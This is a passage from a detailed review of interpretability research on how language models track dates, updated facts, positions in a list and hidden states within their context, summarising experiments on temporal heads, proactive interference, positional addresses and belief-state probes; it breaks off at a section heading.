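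The researchers averaged the activations for each action at intervals during the reasoning and subtracted the mean of the four actions. Over about the first 7,000 tokens, the representation of "attack" became more like those of the words that meant "pick up" under other sets of names. It also became less like those of the other three actions, partly because of the subtraction. The four centred vectors sum to zero, so a vector that moves towards its counterpart tends to move away from the rest.

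Qwen2.5-32B, the model from which Alibaba trained QwQ, showed almost the same change when it only read QwQ's reasoning, so reasoning models are not the only ones that can adapt their representations. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning models differ in producing the long text in which the adaptation can happen.

To test whether the adapted representations help, they took the vectors for each action from late in the reasoning on 40 solved puzzles. They then mixed these into an early stretch of the reasoning on 100 other puzzles, one part new vector to two parts existing activation. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 14 sets of names.

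| Layer | Vectors from the same names | Vectors averaged over all names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Three of the eight gains in the table were individually statistically significant: both gains at layer 20 and the gain for averaged vectors at layer 40. None would remain significant after a strict correction for eight tests. The largest gain for any one set of names was 11 points, but that figure uses the best of the four layers.

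Other interventions also had small effects. Subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. Replacing the activations at each action name with that action's averaged vector worked better than using another action's vector, but the model stayed reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector. In an exploratory test, adding mismatched vectors at layer 30 or later improved accuracy about as much as adding the correct ones.

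The adapted representations probably contribute to QwQ's success, but these results leave most of it unexplained. A simpler explanation is that the model uses its written reasoning as a record. Once it has written out what "attack" does and which blocks it has moved, it can refer back to those statements later, even if its representation of "attack" is imperfect.

### What separates success from failure

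Researchers have tested several possible explanations directly, by changing one feature of the prompt or the response.

| Difference | Direct comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure stated or inferred | Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with coordinates | Usually much higher accuracy |
| Immediate or delayed use | Lepori and colleagues moved the walk to the user's message | Much lower accuracy in open models |
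| One step or several | *Context Is King* varied the number of steps in a redefined week | Much lower accuracy beyond one step |
| Written reasoning or none | Lepori and colleagues restricted reasoning in Gemini 2.5 | Often worse for Pro, mixed for Flash |
| Demonstrations or none | Matsutani and colleagues added solved examples from other graphs | Higher accuracy |

Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing. With coordinates, the model can find a word two rows down by adding two to a number and finding the matching entry. Moving the walk to the user's message adds a lookup as well as a delay. The answer to a one-step question about the redefined week is next to the query word in the prompt, unlike the answer to a three-step question. In each case, the easier version leaves the model less to work out before it can read the answer from the text. This may explain the pattern better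 than a general ability or inability to use layouts.

Written reasoning can simplify a hard problem in the same way, by turning it into a series of single lookups. That worked for the redefined week, where the prompt already gave the full order. On a grid, the model first has to reconstruct the layout from hundreds of steps, and an early mistake in its notes can make everything after it wrong. The Gemini results fit this account, since accuracy reached the maximum once the prompt supplied the coordinates.

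The experiments so far don't show whether a model that reasons successfully uses the layout its activations have formed from context or relies on text it has written instead. *Context Is King* leaves the geometry during free reasoning to future work. The interventions on QwQ come closest, but they changed the representations of four actions whose rules the prompt had stated, not a layout that the model had inferred. If an open reasoning model solved the grid task, removing the layout from its activations after it had written down the words' positions would help settle the question. The model would then start making mistakes if it depended on the layout, but not if it worked from its notes.

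## Facts that hold only for a period: how dates select the answer

In the redefined week, the prompt supplied a new answer that conflicted with the stored one. Many facts already have conflicting answers in the training text, because the world changed during the years it covers. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct completion until the text gives a year. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a fact as a function of time, a list of answers that each have a start and end date.

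A model could handle the year in two ways. It might store Real Madrid and Juventus as separate values and use the year to select one. Or the year might change the representation of Ronaldo, so that Ronaldo in 2020 is in effect a different concept from Ronaldo in 2010.

### One name with two years

Given the prompt "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year could influence the model's answer through three words. Attention can carry the year to "Ronaldo", so that the activation at the name already reflects 2020. Attention can also carry the year to "played", which states the relation, or to the final "for", from which the model computes its answer.

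The year is available early enough for any of these. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a feed-forward step into a few readable parts. It found that layers 4 to 7 contain both parts that respond to years in general and parts that respond to particular years.

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tracked how information about the year moves through four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used only facts from 2010 to 2020 for which the model gave correct, different answers for at least two years. Each prompt had five solved examples about other names, years and relations, followed by the question.

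They first stopped one part of the prompt at a time from attending to the year, over nine neighbouring layers. Doing this to the name, "Ronaldo", in the early to middle layers made the correct answer less probable, as did doing it to the final token, "for", from the middle layers onward. Doing it to the relation had little effect. The year therefore affects the answer mainly through the name and the final token.

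Next they used activation patching, which in the example means running the 2010 question but replacing the activation at "Ronaldo" with the one from the 2020 question. The score for the 2020 answer rose, the score for the 2010 answer fell, and the scores for the same name's answers in other years barely changed. The activation at the name therefore favours the player's club for the year in question over his other clubs.

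Most of the useful change that the year makes to a name's activation is specific to that name, rather than a shared "2020" marker that later layers use to find the answer. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between the 2010 and 2020 activations at other names and added that average to the 2010 activation. They also blocked all attention to the year, so that the model couldn't get it elsewhere. The real 2020 activation recovered 24 to 38% of the difference between the two questions' scores. The average shift recovered at most 10%, and no more than about a quarter of what the real activation recovered in any model. These figures come from the layer where the two differed most, which makes the gap look as large as possible, and an average over only a few names would be noisy. In ordinary text, by contrast, the movement of the weekdays was largely common to all seven.

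"Ronaldo" comes before "played for", so when the model processes the name, the text hasn't yet shown whether the question is about a club, an employer or something else. The activation at the name presumably has to carry information about 2020 that could help answer several questions. The relation then determines which attention heads read from that activation. Niwa and colleagues identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the name changed most with the relation, and removed what those heads carry from the name to the final token. This changed the model's top prediction in 52 to 67% of questions, compared with 8 to 12% when they did the same to similar heads chosen at random.

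The final token also gets information directly from the year. When the researchers replaced only this information with what the token would have received from the other year, they recovered 37 to 49% of the difference in scores, on average. Almost none of that effect remained when they held the feed-forward outputs at the final token fixed. Attention therefore carries the year to "for", and feed-forward steps in the upper layers then turn it into a preference for Juventus.

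The two routes work in parallel. The correct answer gained when only the name could read the year and when only the final token could, and these two gains added up to within 7% of the gain when both could. Together the routes supplied 69 to 90% of the year's full effect, and weakening the route through the name didn't strengthen the other. Of the questions that at least one route helped, both routes helped 73 to 82%, or 42 to 66% if very small gains don't count.

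The balance depends on the relation. The table gives the ranges across the four models.

| Measure | Position a person holds | Sports team a person plays for |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two routes' gains that came through the name | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Rise in the correct answer's score after patching the name, as a share of the difference between years | 0.59–0.77 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Share of the score difference recovered by changing only what the final token reads from the year | 0.16–0.23 | 0.43–0.68 |

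A model's answer about Ronaldo's club depends more on the year it reads at the end than on any change in its representation of the player. For a politician's office, the change in the representation at the name matters more, for reasons nobody knows.

All the prompts were in English and began with the year. The first route couldn't exist if the year came after the name, as it does in ordinary questions like "Which team did Ronaldo play for in 2020?" The name's representation therefore can't be the only place where a model handles dates.

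### Temporal heads

A model might instead have a few components that handle dates in general. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for such components in three older models in *Does Time Have Its Place?*. They estimated how much each connection in a model contributed to the correct answer for facts dated 1999, 2004 and 2009, and kept the important connections as a smaller network. They did the same for unchanging facts, such as the colour inside a fruit. In Llama 2 7B, two attention heads, in layers 15 and 18, appeared in almost every smaller network for dated facts and in none for unchanging ones. They called these temporal heads, and found one each in Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3 mini.

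They then set the output of these heads to zero. The first two results columns show the average probability of the correct answer, in percent. The last column shows a score for how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones on TriviaQA, a general quiz.

| Model | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | General quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
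| Phi-3 mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The effect is selective, but most of the model's recall of dated facts survives. The size of the effect also varies widely between kinds of fact. Nearly all of the fall in Phi-3 comes from national defence budgets, where the probability dropped from 73.7 to 11.5. Across the other six categories it went from 29.1 to 28.4. About half of the fall in Llama 2 comes from questions about each year's most successful films. Removing the heads made almost no difference for athletes' teams, where the probability went from 41.9 to 40.0 in Llama 2, 32.4 to 32.0 in Qwen and 24.4 to 24.8 in Phi-3. The probability fell further for presidents, from 80.7 to 75.6 in Llama 2 and from 57.2 to 49.4 in Qwen.

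Recalling a dated fact therefore does not always depend on these heads. Other heads may serve the same function, and the researchers found several "backup" heads that appear in a smaller share of the networks for dated facts.

Two further results support the idea that the heads carry information about time. First, the same heads also showed up, though less strongly, when the prompt identified 2004 only as the year of the Athens Olympics, so they don't depend on the year being written in digits. Second, the researchers took a head's output from prompts about 2009 and added it at the date in a prompt the model had answered wrongly, which changed the answer from "Vladimir Putin" to the correct "Dmitry Medvedev". They tried this with every head in the model, and the layer-18 head they had already identified succeeded most often.

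Park, Yoon and colleagues also conclude that the model treats a subject in a given year as a "unique entity". They corrupted parts of a prompt about Lionel Messi's team in 1999 and found that restoring the activations at his name helped most. But corrupting his name removes his identity as well as any information about the date, so restoring it should help with almost any question about him. The patching by Niwa and colleagues is much better evidence for the name's role, because only the year differed between the two runs.

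### How reliably the year changes the answer

Niwa and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their two routes describe success. Failure is common. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, built a test called TimeStress from 2,003 well-known facts that held for more than three years and then ended. It pairs a correct date with an incorrect one and keeps the answer the same, for example:

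- In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama
- In 1998, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama

A model wins the comparison if it gives "Barack Obama" a higher probability after the first question than after the second. Of 18 models from 2023 and 2024, the best five won 72 to 83% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A model could rank Bill Clinton above Obama for both years and still win, because the right answer doesn't have to come first.

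In this test, a fact counts as robust only if the model wins every comparison for it. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, met this standard for 6% of facts, and most of the others met it for no more than 2%. The standard is very strict because each fact involves hundreds of comparisons. The kinds of error the models make are more informative than the 6% figure.

Some errors involve dates far from the right period. The researchers measured each date's distance from the middle of the period in multiples of the period's length. For Obama's eight-year presidency, a distance of 3 means 24 years from early 2013, such as early 1989. They looked at facts a model seemed to know well, where it preferred the correct date in at least 95% of comparisons. Of the incorrect dates that the model still preferred to a correct one, 28% had a distance of at least 1 and 9% had a distance of at least 3.

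Models also make errors when the date becomes more precise. If Obama was president throughout 2011, he was also president in March 2011 and on 21 March 2011. The researchers took facts that a model had handled perfectly at one level of precision (year, month or day) and tested them at another. Among the five most robust models, 38% of these transfers failed. Explaining in the prompt that years consist of months, and months of days, lowered the failure rate only to 32%.

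Years in which a fact began or ended also scored well above years in which it was false. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that training texts mention a presidency most often alongside the years when it started and finished. If so, the model may have learned to link an answer to particular years rather than to a period with a beginning and an end. That would also help explain why it has trouble with months and days.

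In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, on reworded questions. When they asked one model which team Bernardo Corradi played for in 2006, it answered "Fiorentina". When they replaced the year with "17 years ago", it answered "Inter Milan". When they asked when he had played for Fiorentina, it said he never had.

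The averages show the same weakness. When a relative date replaced the year, the models lost 28 to 50% of the answers they had got right. Of the facts they could answer when given the time, they failed on 47 to 68% when they had to supply the time instead. A list that pairs each answer with its dates should work in both directions, so whatever the models store is less flexible than such a list.

Moving the year from the end of the question to the beginning raised scores in all six models, by 0.6 to 4.8%. One would expect this if an early year can also affect the answer through the model's representation of the name, but the difference is small and the study didn't measure the models' internal activity.

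The models respond to the year in a question. When Wallat and colleagues changed the year by one, the share of questions to which GPT-4 gave the original answer fell from 43.1% to 13.3%. This drop may not be a failure, because the correct answer can change from year to year. The exact figures may also be wrong, because the results for a one-year shift and a ten-year shift are within 0.1 points of each other for all six models, which looks like an error in the table.

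### Questions without a date

When Wallat and colleagues removed the year from their questions, the models lost 40 to 49% of their correct answers. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a question without a year may have several good answers. But the models still gave more than half of their correct answers, so they didn't need the date for those. Mistral 7B, for example, correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010, so Sharif seems to be its default answer to this question.

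A model may treat an undated question as a question about the present and fill in the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have a consistent current year to fill in. One test asked the model for the year. The other used verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", but if the year is in the future, it should continue with "will" or "is". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones.

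In 13 base models, the year implied by the model's grammar was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The year the model stated became consistent only after developers tuned it as an assistant. The two years usually agree after this tuning, but instructions affect them differently. The researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model with prompts that give the current year, then gave it target years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It stated the right year for 94.6% of the targets, but its grammar matched only 1.7% of them. For the more recent Qwen3.5, the figures were 100% and 1% in the 9B version, and 100% and 53% in the 27B version.

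In OLMo 2 7B, a single direction in the activation at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22, controls whether the verb is past or future. The researchers found this mechanism for the implied year but no comparable one for the stated year. They also tried to recover a current year from the model's answers about facts and got no clear result. An undated question is therefore probably not equivalent to the same question with "now" filled in. Each fact may have its own default answer, which depends on how often the training text repeated each possible answer.

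### Facts that changed after training

If a fact changed after a model's training data ended, adding a year to the prompt cannot select the right answer, because the model never stored it. GPT-5's reported cut-off is September 2024. Without a search tool or a document, a user who asks it about a 2025 club transfer can at best get the player's previous club or a reply that the answer is unavailable.

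*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* separates two kinds of wrong answer to such questions: stale recall, where the model gives an answer that was correct at the time of training, and confabulation, where it gives one that was never correct. Both are factual errors, but only stale recall shows that the model learned the fact's history but not its latest change.

A model that gives an outdated answer may still contain the newer one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when asked to answer without options. In those cases, the models had the newer answer, but the older one was the stronger default.

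The reverse problem arises when a user wants a model to ignore information from after some date, for example to test an investment strategy on past data without hindsight. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) asked models to predict events whose outcomes might already be in their training data. When the prompt stated an earlier date, the share of facts that GPT-5 reported knowing fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Guessing would score about 27%. GPT-4o's reported knowledge fell from 33% to 4%, while its accuracy stayed about the same (43% and 44%). Both models were therefore still using the later information when they made predictions, even though they reported knowing almost none of it.

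In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), a model told to assume that it was 1 January 2011 listed five facts about the actress Emma Watson. The list included her appointment as a UN ambassador in July 2014 and her graduation the same year, which the model labelled "after the cutoff".

So a year in the question has a different effect from a date that applies to the whole conversation. The year in "In 2010, Ronaldo played for" helps the model select one stored value over another. To follow "Assume today is 2011", the model must suppress everything it has stored about later years, and neither of the two routes that Niwa and colleagues describe would do that.

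### Stored values or a reshaped concept

The evidence suggests that the model stores several values for a fact and uses the date to select among them. This selection is spread across the network and works partly by changing the concept's representation. Changing only the year in a question can strengthen one of the answers associated with a name and weaken another without affecting the rest, which is hard to explain unless the model stores the answers separately. For athletes' teams, most of the selection happens at the final token and doesn't require changing the athlete's representation.

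For political offices, the larger part of the date's effect occurs at the politician's name. There, the model can both select a stored value and move the concept. It does both if it looks up what was true of a politician in 2015 and writes the result into the activation at the name. The place claim then fails because the movement carries information specific to that person in that year.

We don't know whether the relations claim also fails, because Niwa and colleagues measured how the changed activation affected answers, not its distances to other names. If the date reshapes the concept in the stronger sense, "Ronaldo" after "In 2020" should lie closer to other Juventus players of that year than "Ronaldo" after "In 2010" does. Testing this would require first subtracting the average shift between the two years, and a second set of names whose clubs didn't change. Another useful test would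 patch the activation at the name between two years when the player was at the same club, such as 2010 and 2012. If the activation holds the club, the swap shouldn't change answers about clubs. If it holds the player and the year separately, the swap could still change answers about anything else that happened between those years.

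## Facts that are updated within the text

A date in a question can select one of several answers that a model learned in training. A text can also change a fact partway through, by moving an object, revising a value or contradicting something the model learned. Suppose a story reads "The key was in the box. Sam moved it to the drawer." A model could determine where the key is in three ways. It could replace the box with the drawer after the second sentence, so that later computations use only the drawer. It could keep both locations and choose between them when asked a question. Or it could store no current location and work it out from all the relevant sentences whenever it needs to.

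If a text says an object is in a box and a second sentence says it was moved to a drawer, the model can't literally replace the old location with the new one. The activation at "box" depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the second sentence can't change it, and every later token can still attend to it. At most, the model can write "drawer" into a later activation and read the answer from there.

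The three methods should produce different errors. If the model replaces the old value with the new one, it shouldn't matter how often the key moved before. If it keeps every value, each earlier place is another candidate answer, so more moves should cause more errors, and the wrong answers should be earlier places. If it works out the answer from the whole text, difficulty should depend on how many updates build on one another.

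### Errors grow with the number of updates

Psychologists call it proactive interference when old associations interfere with new ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a memory test of this effect for language models. Their prompts were streams of updates such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock", with the categories interleaved at random. Each of the 46 categories had between 3 and 400 successive values, and the model had to give the last value for each category.

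Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. The wrong answers were mostly values that the text had already overwritten. Accuracy also fell when the researchers held the length of the prompt constant, so length alone can't explain the drop. Larger models did better, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to forget earlier values helped only slightly.

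Wang and Sun describe the decline in accuracy as universal and heading towards zero. At 400 updates, all but one of the models in their second-largest size group had reached zero, but the largest models were still fairly accurate, so the claim is an extrapolation for them. The shape of the decline also depends on how the updates are arranged. When the updates came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

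In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models about one variable at a time and compared prompts of equal length with and without overwritten values. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when no values were overwritten and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, and none was a value absent from the prompt. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion weights tolerated more updates but still made errors with 64 old values, although they correctly answered every 320-line prompt that had no overwriting. In all seven of its errors, GPT-4o gave one of the two most recent old values.

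Written reasoning helps some models much more than others. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. The test format also affects which errors a model makes. On a set of questions about changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without multiple-choice options, but old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answer and 29.4% when it picked from a list. A multiple-choice test can therefore understate how often a model answers with old values.

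### How an old value wins

A model that wrongly gives an old value can still encode the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe on the final-layer activation at the answer, using dialogues in which a user's preferences change. When the models wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.2 to 6.4% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe's scores were about 7% lower than on correct answers, so the information had weakened slightly.

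The researchers attribute the errors to attention. At the answer position, an attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. In a simplified one-layer model, the probability of copying a value equals its share, so for a current value *c* and an old value *o*

log [*P*(*c*) / *P*(*o*)] = (*s*_c − *s*_o) / *T*

where *s*_c and *s*_o are the scores and *T* sets how strongly the shares depend on them. If there are *k* old values with the same score, the current value's share is

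*P*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + *k* · *e*^(−(*s*_c − *s*_o)/*T*))

Suppose the current value gets four times the share of each old value. Its share is then 80% with one old value, 50% with four, 20% with 16 and 6% with 64. Between one and 16 old values, each doubling of the number of old values lowers the share by 13 to 17 percentage points, so the decline is roughly log-linear.

This explanation is incomplete. In the example, the current value always has the largest single share, so a model that gives its most probable answer would never be wrong. Such a model would give an old value only if that value scored higher than the current one. If scores vary, this becomes more likely as old values accumulate. Repeating an old value or placing it in a favourable position could also raise its score.

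The researchers also tested attention's role directly. For 120 prompts on which Qwen failed, they made versions on which it succeeded, keeping the values in the same positions but renaming the variable in the earlier assignments so that they no longer concerned the same one. They then copied parts of the successful runs into the failed ones. Copying late-layer activations restored 78.1% of the difference in scores between the current and old values, while copying early or middle ones restored nothing. Copying only the vectors that attention uses to score the old values restored 49.2% of the difference, but doing the same for the current value made it worse by 21.3%.

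An experiment on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, provides direct evidence against replacement. Repairing the vector that attention uses to find the latest update corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came in between. The old value can therefore still determine the answer after a successful update. Shifting attention towards the current value at the end also corrected most old-value errors in several model families, without retraining. These results are consistent with a model that keeps every value and chooses between them late.

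### Finding a fact by its place in the text

To choose between values, a model needs some way to tell them apart. Zhou found that the activation at the end of a question carries information about where in a list the relevant fact appeared, and proposed a formula for it:

*h* = *c* + *a*ₚ + *ε*

Here *h* is the activation, *c* is an offset shared by all questions about one text, *a*ₚ is the address of the *p*th fact, and *ε* is an error. The addresses are supposed to be the same for every text, so if a text says what Alice eats and then what Bob eats, changing the question from Alice to Bob should move the activation by *a*₂ − *a*₁, whatever the names are. If the text mentions Bob first, the same change should move the activation in the opposite direction.

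Both predictions held well. With new names, the movement had an average cosine of 0.93 with the expected direction in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Zhou swapped the facts, the cosines between the two movements were −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. Adding filler between the facts showed that the addresses depend on the number of facts, not the number of tokens. Where counting facts and counting tokens gave different predictions, adding an address vector led Qwen to the fact at the expected place in the list 72 percentage points more often than to the fact at the expected distance in tokens.

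Zhou also replaced the whole activation at the end of a question with one from a question about a different text. When the other question concerned the second fact in its text, the model usually answered with the second fact in the current text (80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama, averaged over several pairs of positions). In these cases, the activation had carried over the fact's position but not its content. In one Gemma example, the current text had "apple crumble" first and "pear tart" second, and the other text had "baked trout" second. Swapping the activation at layer 22 produced "pear tart". Swapping it at layer 33 produced "baked apple crumble", because by then the activation held "baked", the first word of the other answer.

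The effect also occurs in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, though it is weaker than in lists of identically structured sentences. In the paragraphs, adding an address vector selected the intended fact in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama, compared with 80.5%, 52.2% and 29.3% when the same facts were listed. The effect develops early in training. After 5 billion tokens, a version of OLMo 2 7B still represented questions by the person they named. By 42 billion tokens, it represented them by order of mention, though it answered only half of them correctly.

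In longer lists, the later addresses are closer together. With eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. Zhou's facts never changed, but if each update gets its own address in the same way, the current value and the one just before it would be especially easy to confuse. This could explain why so many of the errors that Guo and colleagues recorded were values that had recently been replaced.

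Larger models seem to use similar addresses. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama 3 70B on stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second and stores these marks together in its representation of the drink. At the question, it uses the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to find that the answer is the second drink, and only later retrieves "coffee".

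They tested this with a second story in which the answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned. Copying the last token's activation from that story into the original at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Since "beer" was not the answer to either story, the activation must have encoded the drink's position in the story at the earlier layers and the drink itself only later. These results come from 80 cases that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what happens when it answers incorrectly.

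Prakash and colleagues also added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which changes what Bob should believe about Carla's cup. The model again appears to choose late, leaving a marker at that sentence and following it back when it processes the question. However, the contents of a container never change after a character fills it, so these stories don't test how a model handles a value that the text overwrites.

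### When order of mention and order of events differ

In the text "The key is in the drawer. Before that it was in the box," the place mentioned last is the older one. The comparison below shows how different ways of handling this text differ from one that follows the order of events.

| | "The key was in the box. Now it is in the drawer." | "The key is in the drawer. Before that it was in the box." |
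|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to "Where is the key now?" | Drawer | Drawer |
| Answer if the model takes the last place mentioned | Drawer | Box |
| Address of the correct fact, by order of mention | Second | First |
| Address of the correct fact, by order of events | Second | Second |

Zhou's hypothesis doesn't imply that a model will answer "box". An address gives a fact's place in the text, not when the fact was true, so the model would have to use "before that" to work out which fact is current. It could then go to the first address and answer "drawer".

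The hypothesis predicts that changing the question from "Where is the key now?" to "Where was the key before?" should move the activation from the second address to the first in the left-hand text, and from the first to the second in the right-hand text, so the two movements should have a cosine near −1. If the model arranged facts by the order of events, both movements would go from the later fact to the earlier one, and the cosine would be near +1. The hypothesis also predicts that adding the vector from the first address to the second should make the model answer "box" when asked "Where is the key now?" about the right-hand text. Nobody appears to have published this test.

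Guo and colleagues measured the closest case, in which some dialogues repeated an old preference after the update. The original wording could suggest that the user had changed their mind again, so answering with the old value was not clearly wrong. They therefore added versions in which the user mentions the old preference but makes clear that it no longer applies. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the old value in 25.5% of cases. In a separate comparison with identical messages, moving such a mention closer to the question raised the rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position.

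So a late mention of the old value can mislead a weaker model even when the text makes clear that it concerns the past. These dialogues mention the old value twice, whereas the key example mentions the box only once, so repetition may have contributed to the errors. But the second comparison held the number of mentions constant, so position matters as well.

### Updates that build on one another

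To find the latest value of a variable, a model only has to identify the right statement. The task is harder when each update depends on the previous ones, because no single sentence contains the answer. An example is working out where the first of three cups ended up after someone shuffled them.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models on such shuffles, with three or five objects and sequences of 100 rearrangements. The obvious method, updating the order after every move, can't handle 100 moves in a network with 12 layers. Information passes from one token to the next only by moving up a layer, so a chain of single steps can't be longer than the number of layers.

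The models instead learned to combine moves in groups. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two has the same effect as moving the first cup to the end. A model can work this out without knowing which cups are involved. If each layer joins neighbouring groups, the groups double in size, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Probes and activation patching both showed this doubling pattern. The researchers found no evidence that the models simulated the shuffle step by step.

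Some models first used a shortcut to narrow down the possible orders. Any rearrangement requires either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can determine which by counting. For three cups, knowing this leaves only three of the six possible orders. Models that used this shortcut tended to do worse on longer sequences. Both types of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, then got steeply worse. The results support the view that models work out the answer from the whole text, but only for models trained for this task. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for ordinary language.

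Large models also have difficulty with long chains of updates. Guo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcel handoffs between 16 warehouse slots, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus answered 18 correctly and reached its output limit on another nine. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state, so their difficulty was in reconstructing it from the log. Grouping could in theory handle 2,048 operations in 11 rounds, but these models may not have learned to do it.

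In one version of the logs, an operation takes effect only when a later line confirms it, so the order of events can also differ from the order in which they are mentioned. Opus answered 12 of 17 of these correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each operation took effect on the line that stated it. This suggests that delayed effects are harder, but a difference of four answers is too small to be sure.

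### A running estimate of something hidden

Sometimes the text doesn't state the current value and only gives evidence about it. Suppose a machine is in state A or state B. At each step it has a 10% chance of switching, then issues a report that is correct 80% of the time. Let *b* be the probability that it was in state A after the last report. Before the next report, the chance of switching changes this to

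*p* = 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)

If the next report is "A", the new probability is

0.8*p* / [0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)]

and if it is "B", the 0.8 and 0.2 change places. Starting from 0.50, one report of "A" raises the probability to 0.80. The possible switch then lowers it to 0.74, and a report of "B" brings it down to about 0.42. If the machine never switched, the two reports would cancel and leave 0.50, so the more recent report counts for more.

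This method also limits the influence of old evidence. However many times the machine reports "A", the probability never rises above about 0.96, and two reports of "B" then bring it below 0.3. A model that tracked facts this way would not get steadily worse at updating them as old values accumulated.

Statisticians call such a machine a hidden Markov model and call the probabilities over its states the belief state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent the belief state of a machine whose output appears only in the prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such machines. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the activations after that point recovered the belief state with a peak *R*²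 between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and machine. Probes trained on shuffled belief states scored very low.

In the two-state machine, the probability that the next report will be "A" is 0.26 + 0.48*b*, so anyone who knows that probability can calculate *b*. A probe that recovers *b* with a high score may therefore only be reading the model's prediction for the next letter. To test this, Balcells and colleagues designed machines in which different belief states give the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later letters. For two of their families of machines, the probes recovered more about the belief state than they could have from the next-letter probabilities alone.

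The researchers also changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different belief state. The models' predictions shifted towards those the new state implied. When the changes were made in late layers, the predictions were about as accurate for the new state as the unaltered models' predictions were for the true one. Inserting a random belief state didn't bring the predictions closer to the target. But changing the belief state also changes the next-letter prediction it contains, and the researchers acknowledge that this could account for the effect. They also selected machines with low randomness and distinctive belief states, so the result may not apply to others.

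A model could have an accurate belief state in its activations without updating it one report at a time. The limit on chains of single steps applies here too, so a model with 32 layers can't carry an estimate through thousands of letters that way. It could instead recalculate the belief state at each letter from the last few. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who uses only the last three to five letters, although on some machines it matched one who uses as many as 11. For many machines, the most recent letters are nearly enough, just as old reports soon stop mattering in the two-state example.

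### When a hidden rule switches

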